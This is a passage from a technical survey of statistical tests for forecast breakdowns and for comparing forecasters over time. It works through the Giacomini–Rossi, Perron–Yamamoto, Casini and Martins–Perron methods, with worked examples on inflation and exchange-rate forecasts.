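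The critical value depends on how many fitting windows the analyst tries. It is 12.78 when the range of windows covers a quarter of the first out-of-sample period, as here (30 of 120 months), and 14.28 when it covers half. In simulations with 300 observations under the fixed scheme, false-alarm rates were 4–6% for a quarter, 6–8% for a half and 9–16% for three quarters, so Perron and Yamamoto recommend one of the smaller ranges.

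The test needs a stable period at the start. If the model had already failed by month 30, the test has no good forecasts to compare the later ones with. It also discards information. In the example with a rise at month 100, the average loss would have to increase by about 0.94 for the test to detect the rise half the time.

### Tests on the total losses

The other two tests use the in-sample losses as well. For each fitting window, from 15% to 85% of the record, the analyst joins the in-sample and out-of-sample losses and looks for a change anywhere in the combined series. The total-loss sup-Wald test allows for one change. The total-loss UDmax test allows for up to five, and uses the largest of the statistics for the best placement of one to five changes. For both tests, the analyst then takes the maximum over all fitting windows.

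This last step doesn't raise the critical values in large samples because, if nothing has changed, every window gives nearly the same coefficients and so nearly the same losses. In smaller samples it can cause extra false alarms. The UDmax test raised them in 10% of samples instead of 5% with 300 observations, a lagged outcome in the model and an allowance for serial correlation. Because these tests use the in-sample losses, the analyst may also need to subtract Giacomini and Rossi's overfitting correction from the out-of-sample losses before running them.

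### Which tests kept their power

Perron and Yamamoto compared the tests in five designs taken from Giacomini and Rossi, with 150 observations and 1,000 samples for each setting. The mean or variance of the series changed one or more times. The forecasting model was a constant, with or without a lagged outcome. The table shows one of the hardest cases, in which the mean switches between −a and a every 50 periods, the model includes the lag, and the tests allow for serial correlation. The figures are the percentages of samples in which a 5% test under the fixed scheme rejected the null hypothesis.

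| Test | a = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown test, split at 40 | 12.9 | 52.6 | 98.4 | 37.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Breakdown test, split at 100 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Largest breakdown statistic, splits 30–120 | 13.8 | 48.1 | 94.5 | 72.3 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| Double sup-Wald | 8.5 | 45.3 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total-loss sup-Wald | 8.8 | 22.2 | 76.2 | 97.7 | 66.4 | 5.0 |
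| Total-loss UDmax | 11.1 | 70.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only the double sup-Wald and total-loss UDmax tests kept gaining power as the change grew in all five designs, and only under the fixed scheme. Perron and Yamamoto recommend the UDmax test first because it usually detects small changes more often. With a constant-only model and the smallest single increase in variance they tried, the UDmax test rejected in 99% of samples and the double sup-Wald test in 60%. But when the variance rose only for the middle 50 periods, the UDmax test rejected in 67% and the double sup-Wald test in 79%. Some of the UDmax test's lead in the table comes from its higher false-alarm rate.

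Perron and Yamamoto then applied the tests to US inflation forecasts from a Phillips curve model, using monthly data from 1959 to mid-2018. The model predicts inflation from its own past values and the gap between unemployment and its sustainable rate. For the breakdown test, they split the record at the start of 1979 or 1984. Under the fixed scheme, with one lag of the unemployment gap, the breakdown statistic never exceeded 1 at horizons from one to twelve months. For one-month-ahead forecasts, the double sup-Wald statistic was 84.7 and the UDmax statistic 98.0, both significant at 1%. The total-loss sup-Wald statistic was only 25.7, which suggests more than one change. The breakdown statistic may have stayed low because calm and turbulent periods fell on both sides of each split and evened out the averages. Under the rolling scheme, no double sup-Wald statistic was significant at 5%.

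These tests assume that the correlation between losses fades reasonably quickly over time. If it persists over very long periods, which is called long memory, losses can stay above or below their mean for years without any change in the mean. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) develops a breakdown test for this situation.

### Deteriorations that are short relative to the record

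All of the tests so far compare averages over fairly long stretches. To catch shorter spells, Casini (2018) divides the out-of-sample period into k blocks of b forecasts, averages the surprise losses in each block, and takes the largest difference between neighbouring blocks. In the simplest version, a 5% test signals instability when

√b × (largest difference) / √Ω > √(4 ln k − 2 ln ln k) + 2.40/√(ln k).

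The right-hand side accounts for the search over blocks and is 4.33 for ten blocks. Another version slides the blocks along one forecast at a time, so the result depends less on where a bad spell falls within them. A version for squared errors divides each difference by the average loss in the later block, which avoids estimating Ω. It relies on the fact that when errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared error is proportional to its mean.

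The advantage depends on the length of the record. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 months, fits the model on the first 500, and the forecasts then go through 50 bad months that fill exactly one of the 50-month blocks in Casini's test. If Ω is 2, the expected loss in those months must rise by 1.47 for the breakdown statistic to centre on its critical value, while a rise of 0.87 is enough for Casini's test. In the 150-month example with ten bad months out of 50, the required rises are 2.0 and 1.9, so Casini's test offers hardly any gain by this measure.

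In practice the bad months also inflate the breakdown test's estimate of Ω, which may be why Casini's test does better in his simulations even when records are short. With 100 to 500 observations, the gains in power were about 30–40% when the instability was short or came late. In the larger samples, the breakdown test was slightly more powerful when the instability lasted for more than half of the out-of-sample period.

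Casini describes this as a trade-off between location and magnitude. His test has about the same power wherever a change occurs, but the sup-Wald test can detect smaller changes in large samples. Casini's test is also poorly suited to gradual decline. If the expected loss rises steadily from 1 to 2 over 50 months, neighbouring blocks of ten months differ by only 0.2, and the null hypothesis allows the expected loss to change smoothly. The analyst must also choose the number of blocks. Casini recommends the smallest number that the theory permits, since more blocks can produce too many false alarms.

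### Setting the false-alarm rate by the cost of a miss

A central bank with quarterly forecasts can't wait for hundreds of observations. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, note that almost ten years after the Great Recession began, each series had gained only about 30 forecast errors. With so little data, a test at the 5% level will miss most moderate breaks. They propose choosing the false-alarm rate by weighing the harm from adjusting a sound model against the harm from keeping a broken one.

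For example, a one-sided test might have a statistic that is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 without a break and 1 with one. At the 5% level, the test misses the break 74% of the time. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the analyst should minimise the sum of their rates by setting the critical value at 0.5, halfway between the two means. Both rates are then 31%. For a larger break that raises the mean to 3, the same rule gives a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, close to the conventional 5%.

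Chiu and colleagues developed their procedure for the Bank of England. They test for a change in the average forecast error instead of the average squared error, because a bias is easier to trace to a particular judgement or model. For each series, they estimate a plausible size of break from how far the bias strayed in 24-quarter windows of the earlier record. They then simulate records without a break and with breaks from a quarter to twice that size. For each size, they find the false-alarm rate that minimises the expected loss, and they take a weighted average of these rates. The simulations reproduce the serial correlation and the small number of observations, so the critical values don't rely on large-sample theory.

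Chiu and colleagues applied this method to forecasts of 13 economic series, comparing the errors from 2012 to 2016 with those from late 2000 to 2011. All but one of the chosen false-alarm rates were above 30%, and some reached 50%. With 13 series and four horizons, a rate of 40% would produce about 21 false alarms if nothing had changed. They therefore treat a rejection as an initial screen, and then analyze the series more closely.

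In their simulations, the approach compared best with a 5% test when the break was of moderate size. When the researcher didn't know the size of the break and the penalty for a false alarm was 1, the average penalty for a break of size 2 was 0.49, compared with 0.98 for a 5% test. For a break of size 5, which a 5% test nearly always detects, the average penalty was 0.15, compared with 0.03 for the 5% test.

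The result also depends on how common breaks are. Adding the two error rates with equal weight amounts to assuming a break is as likely as no break. If only one record in ten contained a break, the best critical value in the example above would be 2.70 instead of 0.5, and the false-alarm rate would be 0.35% instead of 31%. An analyst who uses this approach should therefore state how common she assumes breaks are, as well as how harmful she considers each type of error.

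Chiu and colleagues also propose a version that uses several series together to test whether a break in one forecast, such as wages, matters for another, such as inflation. Using several series increased the power considerably, and many of the chosen false-alarm rates fell to between 5% and 30%. However, these rates are likely to be imprecise, because the links between the series come from a 13-variable model estimated from only 45 quarters of forecast errors.

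## Finding the cause of a breakdown and deciding what to do

A breakdown test can show that a model's forecasts have become worse than its past fit, but not why. In the 150-month example, the average squared error rose from 1.00 to 1.40. Part of that rise is due to overfitting. The outcome may also have become harder for any model to predict, or its relationship to the predictors may have changed. An analyst needs to know how much each contributed before she changes the model.

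### Splitting the rise into three parts

Suppose the outcome depends on k predictors (counting the constant) plus noise,

y = x′β + ε,

where ε has variance σ² and is independent of x. When the fitting window ends, the coefficients change from β to β + Δ and the noise variance rises from σ² to σ² + s. A forecaster who keeps using β now makes an error of x′Δ + ε. The two parts of the error are independent, so the expected squared error is

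E(x′Δ)² + σ² + s = Δ′JΔ + σ² + s.

J = E(xx′) is the second-moment matrix of the predictors, with their average squares on the diagonal and their average products elsewhere. Before the change, the expected squared error was σ². Adding the overfitting gap from the breakdown test gives

expected surprise loss = s + Δ′JΔ + 2kσ²/m.

Giacomini and Rossi derive the same three terms, but their 2005 draft prints the middle one with a factor of one half. This looks like a mistake. The half comes from a second-order Taylor expansion, and it cancels with the 2 in the second derivative of the expected loss, which the draft's appendix gives as 2J. An analyst who used the printed formula would understate the effect of a coefficient change by half.

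In the example, overfitting explains 0.06 of the 0.40, which leaves 0.34. Either a rise in the noise variance from 1 to 1.34 or a shift of 0.58 in the intercept in either direction would account for that.

The damage depends on the predictor's values as well as the size of Δ. A slope change of 0.3 adds 0.09 if the predictor's average square is 1, and 0.36 if it is 4. Changes in the slope and intercept can also offset each other. If a predictor averages 2 with a variance of 0.25, raising the slope by 0.3 and lowering the intercept by 0.6 adds only about 0.02.

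"Noise" here means everything the model leaves out, including predictors the analyst doesn't know about. Perron and Yamamoto consider a case where the outcome stops depending on x and starts depending on z, a variable the forecaster cannot observe. Suppose the coefficient on x falls from 0.5 to 0, the coefficient on z rises from 0 to 1, and x and the original noise each have a variance of 1. With the sample sizes of the 150-month example, the breakdown statistic centres on about 1.1 if z has a variance of 0.1, and on about 3.3 if it has a variance of 4. A t-test of the change in the coefficient on x centres on about 2.8 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, because a more volatile z makes that coefficient harder to estimate. Perron and Yamamoto conclude that the two kinds of test complement each other.

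### Why small coefficient changes are hard to detect

The expected squared error barely changes when the coefficients move slightly away from their least-squares values. The variance used in the breakdown test therefore usually needs no correction for estimation error, but the test also has little power to detect a small change in the true coefficients.

A hundred times as much data makes the breakdown test only about three times as sensitive to a shift in the mean, whereas a one-sided test that directly compares the means before and after the shift becomes ten times as sensitive. Suppose m = n, the noise variance is 1 and Ω, the long-run variance of the losses, stays at 2. For the breakdown statistic to centre on its 5% critical value, the mean must shift by 0.57 with 100 forecasts and by 0.18 with 10,000. The direct test needs shifts of 0.23 and 0.023. Giacomini and Rossi describe the difference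 in terms of order: the breakdown test responds to coefficient changes of order n^(−1/4), whereas the changes studied in the structural break literature are of order n^(−1/2).

This is a weakness only for someone who wants to find coefficient changes. A change that adds 0.01 to the loss does little harm to the forecasts.

When the evaluation loss is not the one used for fitting, however, small changes in the relationship can make the test reject or make the record look better. Suppose the forecaster fits by least squares, but her users count squared errors three times as heavily when the forecast is too low. With standard normal noise, their expected loss is 2. An upward shift of 0.1 in the mean raises it by about 0.18, or 9%, compared with 1% under ordinary squared error. A downward shift of 0.1 lowers it by about 0.14, because the forecasts were already too low for these users.

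### Three checks on the cause

The quickest check is to calculate the mean forecast error. The average squared error equals the square of this mean plus the variance of the errors. If the 50 errors in the example average 0.55, a shift in level accounts for 0.30 of the average squared error of 1.40, which is most of what overfitting does not explain.

The usual standard error is wrong for this check under the fixed and rolling schemes. The mean error is the breakdown statistic with the error itself as the loss, so its variance must be multiplied by the same factor λ, which equals 1 only under the recursive scheme. Giacomini and Rossi simulated unbiased forecasts, using 50 observations for fitting and 150 for evaluation. With conventional standard errors, a 5% test for bias rejected in 32.1% of samples under the fixed scheme and almost never under the rolling scheme. With corrected standard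 errors, the rates were between 4.8% and 5.8%. This simple correction is valid only if the predictors have a constant mean, among other conditions.

The next step is to check the variance of the errors. If it has risen while the mean error is near zero, the cause could be more noise or a change in a slope. For example, if a slope changes by 0.6 and the predictor has mean zero and variance 1, the errors still average zero but their variance rises by 0.36.

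Refitting the model on the later data can separate these two explanations. The new coefficients should fit those data much better than the old ones if the relationship has changed, but only a little better if the noise has increased. The table splits the rise from 1.00 to 1.40 for two possible results of the refit. The estimated noise variance in each period is the sum of squared residuals divided by the number of observations minus k, which gives 1.03 for the first 100 months.

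| | The refitted model does much better | The refitted model does little better |
|---|---|---|
| Its average squared error, months 101–150 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| Estimated noise variance, months 101–150 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Rise due to noise | −0.02 | 0.35 |
| Rise due to changed coefficients | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Rise due to overfitting | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The analyst can use a Chow test to compare the coefficients from the two periods. If the predictors behaved similarly in both, the F-statistic is about 4.9 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, against a 5% critical value of 2.7. The Chow test therefore clearly detects a change in the first case, where the corrected breakdown test was not significant at the 5% level (p = 8.3%). If the noise variance has also changed, she should use standard errors that allow for it. Most tests for a change in coefficients are also sensitive to a change in the distribution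 of the predictors, but Giacomini and Rossi name the predictive tests of Dufour, Ghysels and Hall as an exception.

The second column is weaker evidence than it looks. The noise variance there rose by a factor of 1.34, but with so few observations it would have to rise by a factor of about 1.5 to be significant at 5%. A refit also tests only the predictors already in the model. Rossi cites Ng and Wright's finding that the predictors that would have helped in the 2007–09 recession were different from those that help in normal times. If the refitted model does no better, an analyst should still check whether another variable explains the errors before attributing them to noise.

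### Predicting the next breakdown

Giacomini and Rossi also propose a way to anticipate breakdowns. The analyst regresses the surprise losses on variables she knew when she made each forecast:

SL(t+τ) = δ₀ + δ₁z₁(t) + δ₂z₂(t) + … + error.

Candidates for z include past surprise losses, leading indicators of the business cycle, interest rates and stock market volatility. Past surprise losses are useful when volatility comes in clusters, because a month of large errors then tends to precede another. For a forecast twelve months ahead, though, the latest surprise loss available is from a forecast made a year earlier.

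She then tests the coefficients jointly with a Wald test. With a constant and two indicators, the 5% critical value is 7.81. But this test can reject because of the constant alone, which would mean that losses were high on average but the indicators did not help predict when. To check whether the indicators helped, she should test only their two coefficients, with a critical value of 5.99. The constant also picks up overfitting.

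The standard error of the constant depends on the forecasting scheme, as in the breakdown test. The standard errors of the other coefficients need no adjustment for the scheme as long as the indicators do not affect the variance or serial correlation of the losses. A volatility index could easily violate this condition, and Giacomini and Rossi give a more general formula for such cases. The standard errors must allow for serial correlation in either case.

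The fitted regression gives an expected surprise loss for each date. Suppose the constant is 0.20, the coefficient on the latest known surprise loss is 0.5, and that loss was 2.1. The prediction is 0.20 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.25. With a standard error of 0.40, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1.25 − 1.645 × 0.40 = 0.59. Since this is above zero, the analyst should expect worse forecasts than the past fit implies. The interval is for the expected surprise loss, so a single forecast may still turn out well.

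A regression over the whole record uses losses that nobody knew at the earlier dates. To show that it could have given a warning in time, an analyst would have to re-estimate it at each date using only the data available then.

### The Phillips curve

Giacomini and Rossi applied both methods to US inflation forecasts from a Phillips curve. Their model predicts the difference between average inflation over the next τ months and the current month's rate, using a constant, lags of unemployment, and lags of the change in monthly inflation. Four versions use one or three lags of each variable, and a fifth lets a statistical criterion choose the number of lags. Fisher, Liu and Zhou had earlier found that the Phillips curve gave good one-year-ahead inflation forecasts in 1977–84 but not in 1993–2000.

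They ran the test on two datasets, using squared-error loss and a rolling window for both. The real-time data contain the figures that policymakers had at each date. These data are quarterly and run from 1978 to 2001. With a window of 60 quarters, the forecasts start in 1993, which leaves about 35 forecasts, although the draft's table gives n = 95, apparently the total number of quarters. The revised data are monthly and run to June 2004, with a window of 241 months. The table shows the range of p-values over the five versions.

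| Horizon | Real-time data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | – | 0.004–0.039 |
| 3 months | 0.000 with one lag of each predictor, 0.450–0.874 otherwise | 0.256–0.524 |
| 12 months | 0.000–0.002 | 0.111–0.948 |

The real-time data point to a breakdown at twelve months, while the revised data point to one at a single month. We can't attribute this difference to data revisions, because the two exercises also differ in frequency, window length and forecast period.

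The p-values overstate the evidence for both results. The twelve-month forecasts in the real-time record were made every quarter, so they overlap and cover only about eight separate years. The p-values also come from the statistic without the overfitting correction. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the correction would lower the one-month statistic by about 0.4 with one lag of each predictor and by about 1.0 with three. The smallest one-month p-value would then rise from 0.004 to about 0.01, and the largest from 0.039 to about 0.2.

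To look for causes, Giacomini and Rossi regressed the revised-data surprise losses on inflation volatility and three measures of Federal Reserve behaviour. They measured volatility as the variance of changes in inflation over the previous 241 months. They took the other three measures from Clarida, Galí and Gertler's policy rule, which they re-estimated over rolling windows of the same length. The rule describes how strongly the Fed moved its interest rate in response to expected inflation and the output gap (how far economic activity is from its normal level), and how gradually it did so.

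Inflation volatility was the most consistent predictor, with p-values of 0.024–0.071 at one month and at most 0.010 at the longer horizons. Its coefficient was negative, so higher past volatility went with smaller surprise losses. This makes sense because volatility was measured over a window as long as the one used to fit the model. Later forecasts can easily match the high in-sample loss of a model fitted to turbulent years. After a calm fitting period the in-sample loss is low, so any turbulence that follows looks like a breakdown.

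The evidence on the Fed was less consistent. Its response to the output gap was significant or nearly so at one month, and the gradualness of its rate changes was significant at twelve months. The response to expected inflation was not significant at any horizon. Giacomini and Rossi describe the joint evidence for the three measures as strong at one and twelve months, but only three of the ten p-values were below 0.05, and the others ranged from 0.061 to 0.099. The measures also change very slowly because they are based on 20-year windows. Over 25 years of forecasts, almost any series with a trend could correlate with the surprise losses by chance, and standard errors that allow for only about seven months of serial correlation will not fully account for this.

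There are good reasons to expect some link, however. Rossi points to the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. She also cites McLeay and Tenreyro's argument that a central bank can weaken a predictor by acting on it. If the Fed offsets every inflationary pressure it sees in unemployment, unemployment will stop predicting inflation. Giacomini and Rossi's published abstract still links the breakdown to both inflation volatility and Fed policy.

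Giacomini and Rossi also plotted the predicted surprise losses at twelve months with a one-sided 95% band. They found breakdowns while Paul Volcker chaired the Fed, a period they date from March 1979 to July 1987, but not under his successor, Alan Greenspan. The windows behind the early Volcker forecasts contained much of the calm 1960s, whereas the Greenspan windows included the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s. The Greenspan result therefore means only that the forecasts were no worse than the fit to a turbulent past, not that they were good. The real-time test did find a breakdown at the same horizon in 1993–2001, when Greenspan was chairman. This may be partly because its window started in 1978 and left out most of the 1970s.

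### Responding to an alarm

If the noise has increased but the relationship has not changed, the best point forecast under squared error stays the same, and replacing the model would only add estimation error. The forecaster's stated uncertainty, however, is now too low. Suppose she publishes 95% intervals of ±1.96, based on a noise variance of 1. If the variance rises to 1.40, the intervals will contain the outcome only 90% of the time, and she should widen them to ±2.32. If volatility keeps changing, she can model it directly. Rossi notes that this is standard in finance but many macroeconomic models still assume constant volatility.

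With an asymmetric loss, more noise changes the best point forecast too. A common example is the linex loss, exp(e) − e − 1, where e is the outcome minus the forecast. It penalises forecasts more heavily when they are too low than when they are too high. For normally distributed outcomes, the best forecast is the mean plus half the variance, so if the variance rises from 1 to 1.40, the best forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.70 above the mean. Giacomini and Rossi therefore conclude that an alarm under asymmetric loss, or for interval and probability forecasts, means the forecasts are unreliable whatever the cause.

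The forecaster can widen her intervals before she knows the cause, because the errors have grown either way. But if the relationship has changed, wider intervals leave an avoidable error in the forecasts. If the level has shifted, the simplest repair is to add the recent mean error to each new forecast. If the mean error is 0.55, this removes 0.30 from the expected squared error. Estimating the shift from the last 12 months adds back about 1/12, or 0.08.

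When slopes have changed, the forecaster has to decide whether there is enough new data to estimate them. Using only the r observations since the change adds roughly kσ²/r to the expected squared error, where k is the number of coefficients and σ² is the noise variance. Keeping the old coefficients, estimated from m observations, adds Δ′JΔ + kσ²/m, where Δ′JΔ is the error due to the change. With k = 3, σ² = 1 and m = 100, a change that adds 0.36 justifies switching once 3/r falls below 0.39, or after about eight months. She should wait somewhat longer, because the formula understates the estimation error in very small samples. If the change adds only 0.03, she would need 50 months, and until then the old model forecasts better than the new one.

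Refitting will not help if the predictor no longer predicts the outcome at all. The forecaster then needs other predictors or outside information such as survey forecasts. Rossi describes how predictors fail in financial markets, where other forecasters adopt a successful method and their trading removes the pattern it relied on. She cites Sullivan, Timmermann and White, who found that some trading rules stopped working shortly after publication.

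## Comparing two forecasters through time

Comparing a forecaster with a rival on the same outcomes helps to show whether she has got worse or the period has become harder to predict, since a shock that nobody could foresee raises both forecasters' losses. But the standard comparison uses only the average difference in loss over the whole record. If each forecaster is better for part of the record, those differences can cancel out in the average.

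### The test of equal average loss

Suppose forecasters A and B have both predicted the same P outcomes. The loss differential d is A's loss minus B's, so a positive value means that B did better. The test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995 divides the average differential d̄ by its standard error:

DM = √P × d̄ / σ̂,

where σ̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance of the differentials. If A and B have the same expected loss, DM is approximately standard normal, and a two-sided 5% test rejects beyond ±1.96. With 200 months, an average differential of 0.2 and σ̂ = 1, DM is 14.14 × 0.2 = 2.83, so B is significantly better.

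As with the earlier tests, the result depends on how the analyst estimates σ̂. *ForeComp* (2026) presents an R package with several versions of the test. Some versions allow for the error in σ̂ by using a slightly higher critical value, such as 2.03 for a record of about 80 quarters.

Suppose A's expected loss is 0.6 higher than B's for the first 100 months and 0.6 lower for the next 100. The expected average difference is zero, so the DM statistic centres on zero, as it would for a gap of any size that reversed in this way. That result is correct for someone who had to use one forecaster for all 200 months, but it is little help to someone choosing between them today.

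### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi designed the fluctuation test to follow relative performance over time. It repeats the Diebold–Mariano calculation on short stretches of the record:

1. Choose a window of m forecasts, before looking at the results.
2. Estimate σ̂² from all P differentials, after subtracting their overall mean.
3. For every run of m consecutive differentials, calculate F = (sum of the m differentials) / (σ̂√m).
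4. Take the largest absolute value of F and compare it with a critical value that depends on m/P.

The two-sided 5% critical values that Giacomini and Rossi published are:

| m/P | Window in a 200-month record | Critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 months | 3.393 |
| 0.2 | 40 months | 3.179 |
| 0.3 | 60 months | 3.012 |
| 0.4 | 80 months | 2.890 |
| 0.5 | 100 months | 2.779 |
| 0.6 | 120 months | 2.634 |
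| 0.7 | 140 months | 2.560 |
| 0.8 | 160 months | 2.433 |
| 0.9 | 180 months | 2.248 |

Shorter windows need higher critical values because the test searches more separate stretches. When m equals P, there is only one window, and the test becomes the Diebold–Mariano test, with a critical value of 1.96. An analyst can check any entry by simulation, drawing P independent standard normal numbers, dividing the largest absolute rolling sum of m of them by √m, and repeating this many thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the results is the critical value.

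The best window is about as long as the suspected episode. Suppose B is better by 0.6 for 40 months of a 200-month record and equal to A otherwise, with σ̂ = 1. A 40-month window that fits the episode gives an F centred on 3.79, above the critical value of 3.179. A 20-month window gives 2.68, below its critical value of 3.393, and a 100-month window gives 2.40, below 2.779. Very short windows also produce too many false alarms in finite records, and Giacomini and Rossi's simulations already show this at m/P = 0.1.

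The null hypothesis is that A and B have the same expected loss at *every* date. A constant advantage for either forecaster also violates this null, so a rejection does not show that the ranking has changed. Krueger's documentation for an R function that runs the test describes it as a way to analyse whether the ranking of two forecasts is stable, but states the null as equal performance at all times. An analyst can claim a reversal only if F goes above the upper critical value at some dates and below the lower one at others, or if a separate test finds a change in the mean differential.

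If one forecaster's advantage is constant, a test based on the plain average is better. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* reports a simulation with 80 observations in which one forecaster was better throughout. The Diebold–Mariano test detected this in 92% of samples and the fluctuation test in 65%. When one forecaster became much worse in the last 20 observations only, the Diebold–Mariano test detected the difference in 55% of samples and the fluctuation test in 88%.

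Most plots of the test show F at the centre of its window, which leaves out the newest dates. With 200 months and a 40-month window, the centres run from month 21 to month 181. The last 19 months enter the final windows, but mixed with older data. If A's expected loss rises by 1 in the last ten months, the expected value of the final F is only 10/√40 = 1.58. Detecting a change as it happens requires a sequential comparison, which updates with each new outcome.

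### A reversal inflates its own standard error

In the example with a reversal after month 100, if the noise in the differentials is independent with a variance of 1, F for a 40-month window inside either half centres on 3.25 in absolute value. It would centre on √40 × 0.6 = 3.79 if σ̂ were 1, but σ̂² is calculated from deviations around the overall mean. That mean is zero and the expected differential is always 0.6 away from it, so the switch adds 0.36 to the estimated variance and raises σ̂ from 1 to 1.17. For a gap of 0.3, F centres on 1.82 in absolute value.

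These values are for a window fixed in advance, and the largest value across the 161 windows will usually be higher. By a rough calculation, the test would detect the gap of 0.3 in about 60% of records and the gap of 0.6 in nearly all of them.

This assumes that the analyst knows the noise is uncorrelated and includes no covariances in σ̂. If she allows for serial correlation, the reversal inflates σ̂ further, as a late break does in the breakdown test. The table shows the value around which |F| is centred when she includes four lags with weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a common choice.

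| Gap in each half | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lags | 1.82 | 3.25 | 4.47 | 5.66 | 6.20 |
| Four lags | 1.58 | 2.29 | 2.61 | 2.79 | 2.85 |

With four lags, F approaches a ceiling of about 2.86 as the gap grows, which is below the critical value of 3.179. At moderate gaps, noise can still push the largest F above the critical value. At a gap of 5, the noise is small relative to σ̂, so the test will almost never reject, even though the reversal would be obvious in a plot.

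Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, repeated Giacomini and Rossi's simulations with a standard automatic rule for choosing the number of lags, and the power of the fluctuation test no longer rose to 100% as the gap between the two forecasters grew. The original simulations had assumed uncorrelated differentials and used the simple sample variance.

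| Relative performance changes after | m/P | Highest power of the fluctuation test |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the forecasts | 0.3 | about 90% |
| One third | 0.7 | about 37% |
| Two thirds | 0.3 | about 85%, falling to 70% for larger gaps |
| Two thirds | 0.7 | about 15% |

In the range where power fell, the rule's bandwidth (one more than the number of lags) averaged between 4 and 6, which is not unusual.

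Leaving out the lags to avoid this problem is risky. Martins and Perron also simulated differentials in which each value carried over 75% of the previous one. With a fixed bandwidth of 2, all the tests they studied gave false alarms in nearly 70% of samples. The automatic rule reduced the rate for Giacomini and Rossi's tests to 5–10%. Krueger's function uses zero lags by default.

### Testing for a single switch

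For an abrupt change, Giacomini and Rossi proposed the one-time reversal test. It uses the whole record instead of a short window, and for each possible switch date t it calculates

W(t) = DM² + (d̄₁ − d̄₂)² / [σ̂²(1/t + 1/(P − t))],

where d̄₁ and d̄₂ are the average differentials up to t and after it. DM² responds to a difference in average loss over the whole record, and the other term to a change after t. The test takes the largest W(t) over the middle 70% of the record. The 5% critical value is 9.83.

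In the 200-month example with a gap of 0.6, the averages before and after month 100 differ by 1.2. The second term then centres on about 1.44/(1.36 × 0.02) = 53 with no lags and 26 with four lags. Even with a gap of 0.3, it centres on about 16.5 with no lags and 12.5 with four. This test is therefore much more sensitive to a clean switch in the middle of a record than a 40-month window is. The date with the largest second term is an estimate of when the switch happened.

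A constant advantage can again cause a rejection, through DM², so the analyst should check which term is large before reporting a reversal. The test also uses the same inflated σ̂. Martins and Perron found that the test's power levelled off at around 55–60% when performance changed after one third of the forecasts, however large the change was.

They fix this by estimating the variance after removing a separate mean from each segment, so that a switch no longer counts as noise. They use the sup-Wald test to check the loss differentials for one change and the UDmax test to check for up to five. In the example, the sup-Wald statistic at month 100 centres on about 18 for a gap of 0.3 and 72 for a gap of 0.6, against a critical value of about 8.8. In their simulations, only the UDmax test's power always approached 100% quickly. The sup-Wald test's power sometimes levelled off below 100% when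 performance changed early.

These tests detect only changes, so they miss a constant advantage. Martins and Perron suggest running one of them first and, if it does not reject, then running an ordinary test of equal average loss. They calculate the procedure's false-alarm rate as 0.95 × 0.05, or slightly under 5%, but this counts only false alarms from the second step. If A and B are equally good throughout, the first step adds its own 5%, bringing the chance of reporting some difference to about 9.75%. An analyst who wants 5% overall can run each step at the 2.5% level.

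The inflated variance also affects anyone who only cares about the average. Suppose A is worse by 0.8 for 100 months and better by 0.4 for the next 100, so B is better by 0.2 on average. With a noise variance of 1, DM should centre on 2.83. The switch lowers this to 2.43 with no lags in the variance estimate and to 1.70 with four, at which point the difference in averages is no longer significant. The econometricians David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Yang Zu proposed estimating the variance around a mean that can change over time, which still tests who was better on average but keeps the switch from inflating the variance.

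### Exchange rates

The original application compared two ways of forecasting exchange rates. One used uncovered interest parity, an economic theory that says the difference between two countries' interest rates should predict the change in their exchange rate. The other was the benchmark, a random walk, which always predicts no change.

For the pound against the dollar, in monthly data starting in 1973, Rossi reports a mean squared error of 0.0245 for the random walk and 0.0249 for interest parity. These are probably root mean squared errors, because a mean squared error of 0.0245 would imply typical errors of nearly 16% a month, more than any monthly change in her plot. Either way, the random walk was slightly more accurate over the whole record, and conventional tests find no significant difference. Her fluctuation test shows that interest parity predicted significantly better in the mid-1980s,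 but not after that.

"Better" has a special meaning here. The random walk is a special case of the interest parity model, with all coefficients set to zero. If exchange rates really are unpredictable, the model's forecasts f are pure noise, and they add f² to its expected squared error. Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed removing this penalty. The adjusted differential, for an exchange rate change y, is

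y² − [(y − f)² − f²] = 2yf.

It is positive on average whenever forecasts and outcomes tend to move in the same direction. Rossi uses this adjustment because the models are nested.

A forecast can pass the adjusted test and still be less accurate than the benchmark. Suppose the best forecast is 0.5x, where x has mean zero and variance 1, but the estimated model predicts 1.2x. The adjusted differential averages 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, which favours the model. The unadjusted differential averages 1.2 − 1.44 = −0.24, so a user would have done better with the benchmark's forecast of no change. The adjustment is suitable for testing whether interest rates contain any information about exchange rates. The unadjusted losses are the right ones for choosing between two forecasts as they were issued.

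Martins and Perron re-ran Giacomini and Rossi's exchange rate comparisons, allowing for serial correlation. For the German mark, a significant result in the original paper disappeared. For the pound, the fluctuation test was barely significant with or without the adjustment, but it favoured interest parity with the adjustment and the random walk without it. On the adjusted differentials, the sup-Wald and UDmax tests detected a change at the 1% level, dated to September 1990. The average adjusted differential was 0.0002 before that date and −0.00004 after it.

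But a Clark–West test on the earlier period gave a t-statistic of only 0.33, and Martins and Perron conclude that interest parity was not significantly better in any part of the sample. Their results are hard to reconcile. If 0.0002 is only a third of a standard error from zero, a fall of 0.00024 should not be significant at 1% either, unless the two tests use very different variance estimates. The case for a period of predictability in the 1980s is therefore weaker than Rossi's plot suggests, and it depends on the adjustment.

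### The equity premium

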